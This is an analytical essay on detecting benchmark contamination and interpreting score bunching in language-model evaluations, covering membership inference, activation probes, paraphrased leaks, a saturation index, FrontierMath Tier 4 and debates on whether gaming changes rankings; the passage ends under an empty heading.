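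To test a method for detecting training data, researchers need texts that the model trained on and texts that it didn't. With a commercial model, they usually use old texts for the first group and new texts for the second. In WikiMIA, a widely used test, the old texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the new ones are from 2023 or later. The best published method identified 43.2% of the old texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones.

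Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how little that result means by sorting the same texts without consulting any model. A rule that looked for dates in the text found 52.3% of the old ones, and a simple classifier based on which words appeared found 94.7%. They repeated this on seven more collections and beat the best published result each time, though on some by less than a point. On one, checking whether a scientific paper cited anything from 2022 or later was enough to beat the published method.

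These results show that a good score on such a test can come entirely from the difference between old and new texts, though they don't prove that the methods detect nothing. A fair test uses matched texts, and the methods do badly on it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites a study by Duan and colleagues of the Pythia models, whose training data are public. Membership inference did barely better than chance when the unseen texts came from a held-out part of the same collection as the training data. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the collection, which the models went through only about once, and to near-duplicates that make it unclear which texts count as unseen.

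Braun also reproduces results for models that researchers had deliberately contaminated with one copy of one benchmark and two of another. Six probability-based methods had AUCs between 46 and 53. The AUC is the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random leaked question above a random unleaked one, so guessing would score 50.

Suppose a contamination check flags 6% of leaked questions and 5% of unleaked ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a positive result. If the prior probability that a question leaked is 30%, a flag raises it to 34%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to just under 30%.

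Pooling the weak evidence from many questions is more promising, and it lets the order test work on a whole benchmark file. But pooling also adds up any differences unrelated to contamination between the suspect questions and the ones the evaluator compares them with. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviewed 50 papers on detection methods and found in its case studies that some of the methods' untested assumptions fail in several settings. Braun suggests that benchmark makers hold back a random share of their questions at release, so that later evaluators have a comparison set that differs from the published questions only by chance.

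### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, might show that it has seen a question even if its word probabilities don't. Braun looked for such evidence by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to tell suspect questions from reference questions.

A probe will use any difference between the two sets, including dates and topics, so Braun added several safeguards:

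1. A classifier that sees only the text tries to tell the sets apart. If it succeeds, the method gives no verdict.
2. For benchmark questions, the probe reads the activations before the model has seen the answer. Otherwise it might detect that the model is good at the question, which is what a leak is supposed to explain.
3. Braun splits the clean reference set into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the real sets do. The probe's accuracy on these at each layer serves as a placebo, and he subtracts it from the real result.
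4. He shuffles the labels many times and retrains the probe each time, to see how large a result chance produces.

On WikiMIA, the text-only classifier was right about 86% of the time, so the method's result was inconclusive. In four well-matched comparisons with Pythia models, the method detected no contamination.

The hardest test used two models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with a random part of PIQA, a commonsense benchmark. One had trained on seven copies and the other on 50. Braun tried the probe on each model with two lengths of text, and one of the four results looked significant (p = 0.0075), for the model trained on seven copies. The model trained on 50 showed no effect, although a memory effect should be stronger with more copies.

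The problem was the placebo, which depended on a random split. When Braun redrew that split eight times, the placebo figure he was subtracting varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance results did. Allowing for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and none of the four results counted as a detection.

That is a weak result for 50 copies, given that the order test had easily detected every benchmark with ten copies or more. Models may still have such a trace, because in simulations the method could reliably detect only differences of at least one to two points in the probe's accuracy, and a simple probe can miss a more complicated pattern. This evidence is therefore too weak to rule out contamination, and the method can't be used on closed models.

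### Reworded questions

Searching the training data for matching words misses questions that somebody has reworded. Soofi S, an open German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium, is one example. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed in July, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, that the model's training data included paraphrased GPQA questions in English and in machine-translated German.

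The team says the contamination was accidental. It had meant to train on paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its makers published the test questions under the default label "train", and the program that selected the data relied on that label. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

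The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout training and saw nothing odd. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and a set of MMLU science subjects by 9.0. Droste and colleagues conclude that heavily diluted paraphrases produce a slow rise that looks just like real improvement. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so each score had a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, and even a fairly abrupt jump might have been mistaken for noise.

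People outside the project found the questions by reading the published dataset. If the consortium had kept its data private, as most developers do, the leak would probably have gone unnoticed. The team withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated every model's average without them, and released a corrected dataset. It has not estimated how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak. It now checks each benchmark against a list based on the original publication, which should prevent this mistake. It will also screen future data for word sequences that also appear in its tests, but that screen could easily miss more paraphrases.

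Such duplicates may be common even when nobody makes them on purpose. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* searched the training data of Olmo 3 by meaning instead of wording. According to its summary page, *soft contamination*, the search found equivalents for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for all of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Training on such duplicates raised scores by up to 22 points. Many MBPP exercises are so elementary that any large collection of code will contain something equivalent, which makes the MBPP figure less alarming. The figure still shows that "absent from the training data" is hard to define for easy questions.

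### Models that no longer recite

A model can also learn from a benchmark and later lose the ability to recite it. DeepSeek built its R1-Distill-Qwen models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on text that a stronger one wrote. The 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that could complete 54.6% of MATH-500. After distillation, it completed 2.6% under the same conditions.

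The model may have kept whatever advantage the leak gave its predecessor, but Anand says his results don't prove it. Proof would require a version of the same model distilled from a clean starting point. Either way, the check would find almost no contamination in the distilled model, despite its history. More generally, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later training can erase the signals that contamination checks rely on.

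The results for Olmo 3 suggest a different problem, that flags may not indicate memorization. Anand's searches found 28 MATH-500 problems in ordinary web text, and the looser measure flagged Olmo 3 on only one of them. It flagged the model on 16 of the 163 problems that the searches found in neither the web text nor the training data of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. If the flags came from memory, they should be more common among the problems found in the web text, although the older data are an imperfect guide to what Olmo 3 saw.

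### How many points a leak is worth

The surest way to measure how exposure to test questions affects a score is to add the questions to the training data deliberately. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on data that included questions from seven benchmarks, varying the number of copies per question. They left out 10,000 other questions, and the score on those directly estimates what the models would have scored on the included questions without exposure.

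| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. But these models trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and developers now commonly use more than ten times that ratio. When the smallest model trained on 15 times as much data, even 12 copies made no measurable difference to its score.

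Leaked test questions can fail to raise a model's score because the model forgets them during later training. When Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into one early stretch of training and then continued with fresh text, the advantage shrank until even 144 copies had no measurable effect on the score. When they instead continued by recycling the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but never disappeared. Copies spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, stronger than copies bunched near the end.

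The same thing happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points.

All of these benchmarks were multiple-choice, so a model could answer correctly with only a slight preference for the right option. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, which requires a model to write out a solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on zero to 3,162 copies of the test set. Up to ten copies barely changed the score, but it rose sharply at around 100 and eventually reached the ceiling.

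A long answer gives a model many chances to stray from the text it memorised. If it has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one 2% of the time. Randomness in the output makes straying more likely. For models trained on 1,000 copies, switching from always choosing the most probable token to ordinary random sampling cut the score by a factor of up to 40.

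The experiment also shows unusually clearly that a model can be exposed to a test set without benefiting much. Training on a single copy of the test set made its text markedly more probable to the model, but barely changed the score. The researchers extrapolated that no amount of clean training would have raised the probability as much. This rise seems to contradict the poor record of membership inference, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that MATH may stand out more from ordinary web text. They could also compare each model with an otherwise identical uncontaminated one, which an outside evaluator doesn't have.

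The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, but in Opoku and Banahene's experiment most of the benefit of a leak carried over to paraphrases. The difference may be that Schaeffer's models were far too small to do competition mathematics, so they could rely only on the exact text. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

### Leaks that come back

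A model may still retain leaked test data after the leak has stopped raising its score. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens, with and without five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the beginning. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but by the end they were about the same as the clean models' scores.

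The researchers then gave both versions the same clean post-training, and the gap reopened. It exceeded two points in nearly every case and reached about four in the smallest model. Each gap is weak evidence by itself, because the difference between two scores on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has a margin of error of more than three points either way, even without counting random variation between training runs. The evidence comes mainly from the gap reappearing across models and on both benchmarks.

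After post-training on worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which hadn't leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something general from the leaked questions. That is plausible for HumanEval, but GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so some of the advantage there could still come from memorization.

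Schaeffer and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their heavily contaminated models, where fine-tuning on MATH's clean training set made the memorised test solutions less probable. The two studies differ in model size, number of copies and what they measured, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a large commercial model. An evaluator who has checked only the base model can't assume that leaked test data with no visible effect there will also have none in the finished assistant.

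### What a positive and a negative result are worth

A long exact completion is strong evidence of exposure if comparable models and fresh questions don't produce the same result. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 44 of the 500 MATH problems exactly, while models outside its family completed between 6 and 15. Even if guessing accounted for 15 of Qwen's completions, about 29 would remain unexplained. A flag from the looser measure on a six-word ending is very weak evidence, as is a membership inference score without matched texts.

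A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because most checks look for only one kind of leak. Suppose that half of all leaks are exact copies that the model can still recite, and that a check catches 90% of those and none of the others, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It therefore detects 45% of all leaks. If the prior probability of a leak is 30%, a positive result raises it to 95%, but a negative result lowers it only to 19%.

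When exact copies of test items leak into pre-training data, the copies that checks miss also tend to add little to a model's score. For example, a few copies seen early in training and since forgotten are hard to detect but barely help the model. This makes accidental leaks in very large training runs somewhat less worrying. The same reassurance doesn't apply to paraphrases, distilled models or leaks in post-training, where a model may gain points without being able to recite any test items.

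## Scores bunching near the ceiling

Reformatting, new questions and leak checks all require extra testing, but anyone can see from a leaderboard whether the best models' scores are bunched, meaning high and nearly equal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores between 92.6% and 96.0% for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The scores could be this close because all three companies trained towards the test, but they might also be close for reasons unrelated to gaming.

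### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest level attainable. If the scores are too close to tell apart but well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation. Five models that all score around 41% on a 300-question test are an example of stagnation, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

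The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another. A high score by one model also doesn't show that a benchmark is saturated. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, with a score of 99.9%. But the next-best model in its table, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%, so the test still clearly separated the two models.

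### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. They take the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, and estimate the standard error of the gap in the usual way, except that they replace the number of questions *n* with its square root:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

They then divide the gap by this standard error and convert the result to the index:

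$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta} \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the two scores are equal, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Values from 0.01 to 0.3 count as low saturation, from 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, from 0.7 to 0.9 as high, and above 0.9 as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%. The formula divides by the square root of the number of questions, 31.6, so the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0651)/31.6), or about 0.060. *R* is then 0.02/0.060, about 0.34, and the index is 0.89, which is high. Dividing by 1,000 instead gives a standard error of 0.0106, an *R* of 1.88 and an index of 0.03, which is low.

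| Questions | Index for 95% and 93%, using the square root | Index using the full number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | practically 0 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of questions as a practical way to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, since the benchmarks in their study have from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions. Related questions carry less information than independent ones, but rarely as much less as the square root implies. The two standard errors Miller reports for the reading test DROP imply that its 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,040 independent ones, whereas the square root is 98.

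Using the full number causes the opposite problem. Five equally good models still get different scores by luck, and if their errors are independent, the best will beat the worst by about 1.6 of these standard errors on average. That gives an index of about 0.07, or "low" saturation, even though the models are equally good. So the index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. In Akhtar and colleagues' own checks, switching from the square root to the full number left the ranking of benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

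The index also has no term for distance from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a proxy for the ceiling, so the best model is always at it. If the scores in the example were 42% and 40% instead of 95% and 93%, the index would rise to 0.97, because chance variation is largest for scores near 50%. They acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. An evaluator who sees a high index therefore has to look at the scores as well to tell saturation from stagnation.

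### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, taken mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 in the top category. Given how the index works, some of the 29 may be cases of stagnation, and the count would probably be much lower if the index used the full number of questions.

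Akhtar and colleagues then looked for benchmark properties associated with saturation. In a regression that included all the properties, age and number of questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks being more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, as the table above shows. The effect of age is weak by itself. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of age also doesn't distinguish gaming from progress, because developers have had more time both to train towards an older benchmark and to build better models. They say that their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

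Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was cited as an example, but findings like this go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and between 89.2% and 95.0% on the second.

Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 29 of the 60 were saturated, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even a complete absence of saturation among the private benchmarks could have been chance. Akhtar and colleagues compared index values, which is more sensitive than counting saturated benchmarks, but four benchmarks are still too few to show that privacy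 makes no difference.

Scores on a private test can reach the ceiling because models really improve, which secrecy does not prevent, so the result would not show that privacy fails to prevent gaming, either. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for private questions with a public design, partly because economic models suggest that people find it harder to game a test when they can't see all of it. Reuel and Koyejo worked on both papers, and the two positions are compatible, since secrecy may keep scores accurate for longer even if they bunch together just as soon.

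### From bunching to gaming

People who read bunching as a sign of gaming can argue that leading companies' models should differ in ability, because the companies use different data, methods and amounts of computing power. On this view, if the models still get almost the same score, something other than ability must be determining it. For an old, public benchmark, the obvious candidate is that every company has trained towards it.

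The second step is the weak one, because a given difference in ability produces a much smaller score gap near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale. Strong models' scores will bunch on any benchmark that has become easy for them, whether or not anybody games it.

Gaming causes bunching only if several developers inflate their scores to about the same level. If only one developer games a benchmark, its model will stand out. Suppose that 80% of gamed benchmarks and 60% of clean ones of similar age show bunching. Bunching then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and raises a 30% prior probability of gaming only to 36%. The real rates are unknown, but the rate among clean benchmarks is surely high, since bunching has at least four other common causes.

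### Mastery

Scores may bunch near the ceiling simply because the models are good at the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of this explanation because leaked answers are unlikely to have caused its high scores. It contains 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wrote the prompts between May and July 2026 and kept 432 of them private. Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, and the five best scored 96% to 98% on a single try.

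The scores are high even though the team kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of simple tasks and makes the newer models' scores good evidence of real improvement.

But these models haven't fully mastered the material. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and estimated the chance that a model would get all four prompts right on four runs each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. For a prompt with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four runs drawn at random are all correct is

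$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A prompt with six correct answers gets a value of 1, but one with five gets only 1/3. The family's score is the product of the values for its four prompts. With this scoring, the average of the five best models falls to 85.8%.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct | Same, maths and algorithms | Same, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
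| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The stricter score spreads the five models over 12 points instead of two. It is also noisier, but it still separates the first and last models better. Judging by the published margins of error, the gap between them grows from about 1.9 standard errors to about 3.0. Most of the difference comes from vision, where the models are 20 points apart.

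Across all the models, about half of the drop comes from prompts that a model gets wrong on every run, so Kelly and colleagues are only partly right to present it as a lack of reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varies from run to run. It has a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four runs and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It fails about 11 prompts nearly every time, and because one wrong answer fails a whole family of four prompts, it fails almost 8% of the families.

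Some of the remaining errors look like the effect of training on familiar material. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. A language model assigned these labels, so the figure is approximate.

### Too few questions

Scores can also bunch because the test is too small to separate models that really differ. In OpenAI's GPQA Diamond results, the best and fifth-best scores differ by 2.3 points. With 198 questions, the standard error of that difference is 2.2 points. If the true scores were 96.0% and 93.7%, an evaluator would need about 1,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number, but 198 would probably still be too few.

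This cause produces stagnation as easily as saturation. More questions of the same kind would solve the problem, without any need for harder ones.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key lowers the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, and several excellent models will bunch there. A faulty grader has the same effect. Akhtar and colleagues cite the plateau on SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject working code.

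A benchmark can have far more wrong answer keys than its makers think. Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one in 20 problems had an error in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

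Tier 4, the research-level part, started with 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 faults had caused the right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and several models levelling off at around 60% would have seemed to be stagnating when they had actually come close to the highest possible score. Some of the faults were probably milder, so the true limit may have been higher. Answer keys for easier subjects are probably more accurate because they are easier to check.

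An evaluator can find suspect answers in the key by looking for questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key's. An expert then has to check those questions, because models can make the same mistake.

### Scores above what the key should allow

A score can also be suspiciously high for a benchmark with known errors. Let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on questions with correct keys, and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers match. Its score is then

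$$S = (1-e)a + em$$

If 60 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, a model can earn at most 940 points from the other questions. A model that scores 97% must therefore have given the official wrong answer to at least 30 of the 60 faulty questions. In general, if a fraction *e* of the keys is wrong, a model that scores *S* (as a fraction) must have matched at least (*S* − (1 − *e*))/*e* of the wrong keys.

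Training on the answer key would explain that very well, but a model can match a wrong key without having seen it. It may reproduce a misconception that the key's writer shared, or predict the answer the writer intended, as Kimi K3 did when it changed its answer in LatchBio's genetics task. If comparable reference models match ten of the 60 wrong keys and the suspect model matches 40, shared misconceptions are a poor explanation.

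This check needs a list of the faulty questions, not just an estimate of how many there are. If an expert rechecks 50 questions and finds three wrong answer keys, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so a score of 97% might or might not be above the limit.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an example of the reassuring result. One public problem from the easier tiers contained a wording error, and several models correctly answered the problem as worded instead of giving the answer its author had intended. A model that had memorised the key would have given the intended answer.

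### Shared training methods

Developers train models on much of the same web text with similar methods, so the models may have similar strengths and weaknesses. They could then get nearly equal scores by failing the same questions, even if no developer trained on the test.

Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail the same prompts. In prompt families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of the family's failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed prompts at random. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, although a manual check had found nothing wrong with its answer. The other three prompts in that family caused few failures.

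Similar training would explain this pattern, but so would one picture being harder to read than the others. The comparison with people is more suggestive, because models did best on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks and worst on vision, while people showed the reverse order. The prompts were chosen to make models fail, which exaggerates the models' weaknesses, but the contrast still makes it less likely that some prompts are simply harder for everyone.

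Shared training can itself be a form of gaming if several developers train their models on the same imitation benchmark questions. To detect this, an evaluator needs a reference model that wasn't trained on those questions, or a test of the same skill in a different style.

### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different response when the evaluator changes the test.

| Cause of the bunching | New questions of equal difficulty | Corrected answer keys | Harder questions on the same skill |
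|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Scores fall | Scores may fall, if the models had learned wrong answers | Scores fall further than those of comparable clean models |
| Mastery | Scores stay near the ceiling | Little change | Scores fall and differences appear |
| Too few questions | Differences appear if the new set is large enough | No change | Differences may appear, if they are larger on hard questions |
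| Wrong keys | Scores rise, if the new keys are right | Scores rise | Depends on the new keys |
| Shared training methods | Scores stay close | No change | Models tend to fail the same questions |

New questions test for gaming most directly, but only if they are as hard as the old ones. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a new version because the older flaws might have been in its models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, which uses flaws from June to August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

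Part of these drops may come from exposure to the older flaws. But OpenAI doesn't show that the new flaws are equally hard to exploit, and it describes the new results as rates of running arbitrary code, which may be a stricter standard than the original score. Both models' scores fell sharply, as they would if the new test were much harder. The 61-point drop therefore doesn't show how inflated the 100% is.

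### FrontierMath Tier 4

Models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in 14 months. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

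Tier 4 was not yet saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI's table still shows large differences between models. Behind GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 73.2%. With 41 problems, these five models' scores give a saturation index of 0.18, which is low, compared with 0.93 for the five best GPQA Diamond scores in the same table. Epoch's verdict is about the ceiling, since every problem has now been solved by at least one model. Tier 4 could still separate the fifth model from the first, but it had almost no room left to measure a model better than GPT-6 Astra.

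Gaming is a reasonable suspicion here because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has privileged access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the held-back problems, but Epoch says the difference is not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems over two runs, including five that were held back.

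GPT-6 Astra's score leaves little room for an advantage from access. Astra missed only one problem in total. Even if all seven removed problems were among the 20 held back, 13 held-back problems would remain. Astra solved at least 12 of those, unless Epoch has since changed which problems it holds back. OpenAI reports the best score from any reasoning setting, which may inflate the result slightly, but one problem is worth only 2.4 points.

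A model can answer a problem correctly using less mathematics than the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. 量子位 quotes the mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, as saying that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This is good evidence of mastery, but only for that one problem.

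Harder questions on the same skill already exist. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the literature contains no complete solution to such a problem for a model to reproduce.

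A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. In further attempts, it solved one of the two in all six tries and the other in all four, so luck is an unlikely explanation. These results support the view that Astra's mathematical ability is real. The low score doesn't suggest that its 97.6% on Tier 4 is inflated, because the Erdős problems are far harder and also require a formal proof. The other four models Epoch tested all scored zero, including three that had scored between 83.0% and 87.8% on Tier 4, so scores on the new benchmark don't yet distinguish those models either.

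## Whether gaming changes rankings or only scores

A benchmark result can support a claim about level (this model solves 85% of such problems) or a claim about order (this model is better than that one). Gaming can make the level wrong but leave the order right. If a leak adds eight points to every model's score, all the scores are too high but the ranking stays the same.

Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks have reliably ranked models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks" and says that accuracies don't replicate even between similar datasets. He accepts most of the critics' complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), describes him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally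 broken — but not unfixable".

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise locking a test set away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned their models against them for years. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. In theory, adaptive overfitting from this reuse should have made the rankings worthless, and Hardt asks why it didn't.

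### Why reusing a test did little harm

The broadest evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part and doesn't tell contestants which examples are in which. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, but their scores on the private part determine the winner. A model fitted to the public part should therefore do worse on the private part.

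Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In nearly all of these, private scores rose with public ones. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores differed by only about a point in the four largest competitions. The clearest exceptions had obvious defects, such as a public test set with only 90 examples or data from only seven people. The gaps among top submissions were still larger than chance would usually produce, so some overfitting probably happened.

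Large test sets explain part of this. Suppose a team builds 1,000 variants that are all truly 80% accurate and make independent errors. The luckiest will score about 81.3% on 10,000 questions, but about 89% on 200. Real variants share most of their errors, so the luckiest one gains even less.

Kaggle is a favourable case, however. Contestants couldn't train on the answers, because Kaggle kept them secret, and they had little reason to fit the public part of the test set when the private part decided the prize. The study is good evidence that adaptive overfitting is usually small on large tests, but it provides no evidence about contamination or targeted optimisation.

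### The same order on different pictures

When Recht's team rebuilt the ImageNet test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), accuracy fell but the order of the models barely changed. But the new photographs came from the same website and covered the same categories, so in *ImageNot* (2024) Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset that differed much more. They kept ImageNet's dimensions, 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, and made everything else as different as they could. They excluded ImageNet's categories and chose pictures from a web crawl by their captions, with no human checking the labels.

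They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent ones, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

Wrong labels can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random and no model's answers match the wrong labels, models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 56% and 49%. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes theoretical work that reaches a similar conclusion about noisy labels.

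The nine designs span a decade of progress, so the differences between them were mostly large and easy to reproduce, while leading language models often differ by only a point or two. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which the order did not replicate cleanly on smaller datasets. They also warn against extending their result to claims about how well scores measure capability.

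### What changed with language models

The ImageNot experiment trained every model architecture on the same images. Language models learn from different and mostly secret collections of web text, so some have had far more training than others on the kind of task in the test. Hardt himself says this threatens rankings: "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test."

Averaging over many tasks can also change rankings without any gaming. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A comes first, first and second, and model B second, second and first, so A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join. They take the last two places on the first two tasks but beat A, though not B, on the third, so A drops to fourth there. A's average is now 2.0 and B leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

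### Training on the test task

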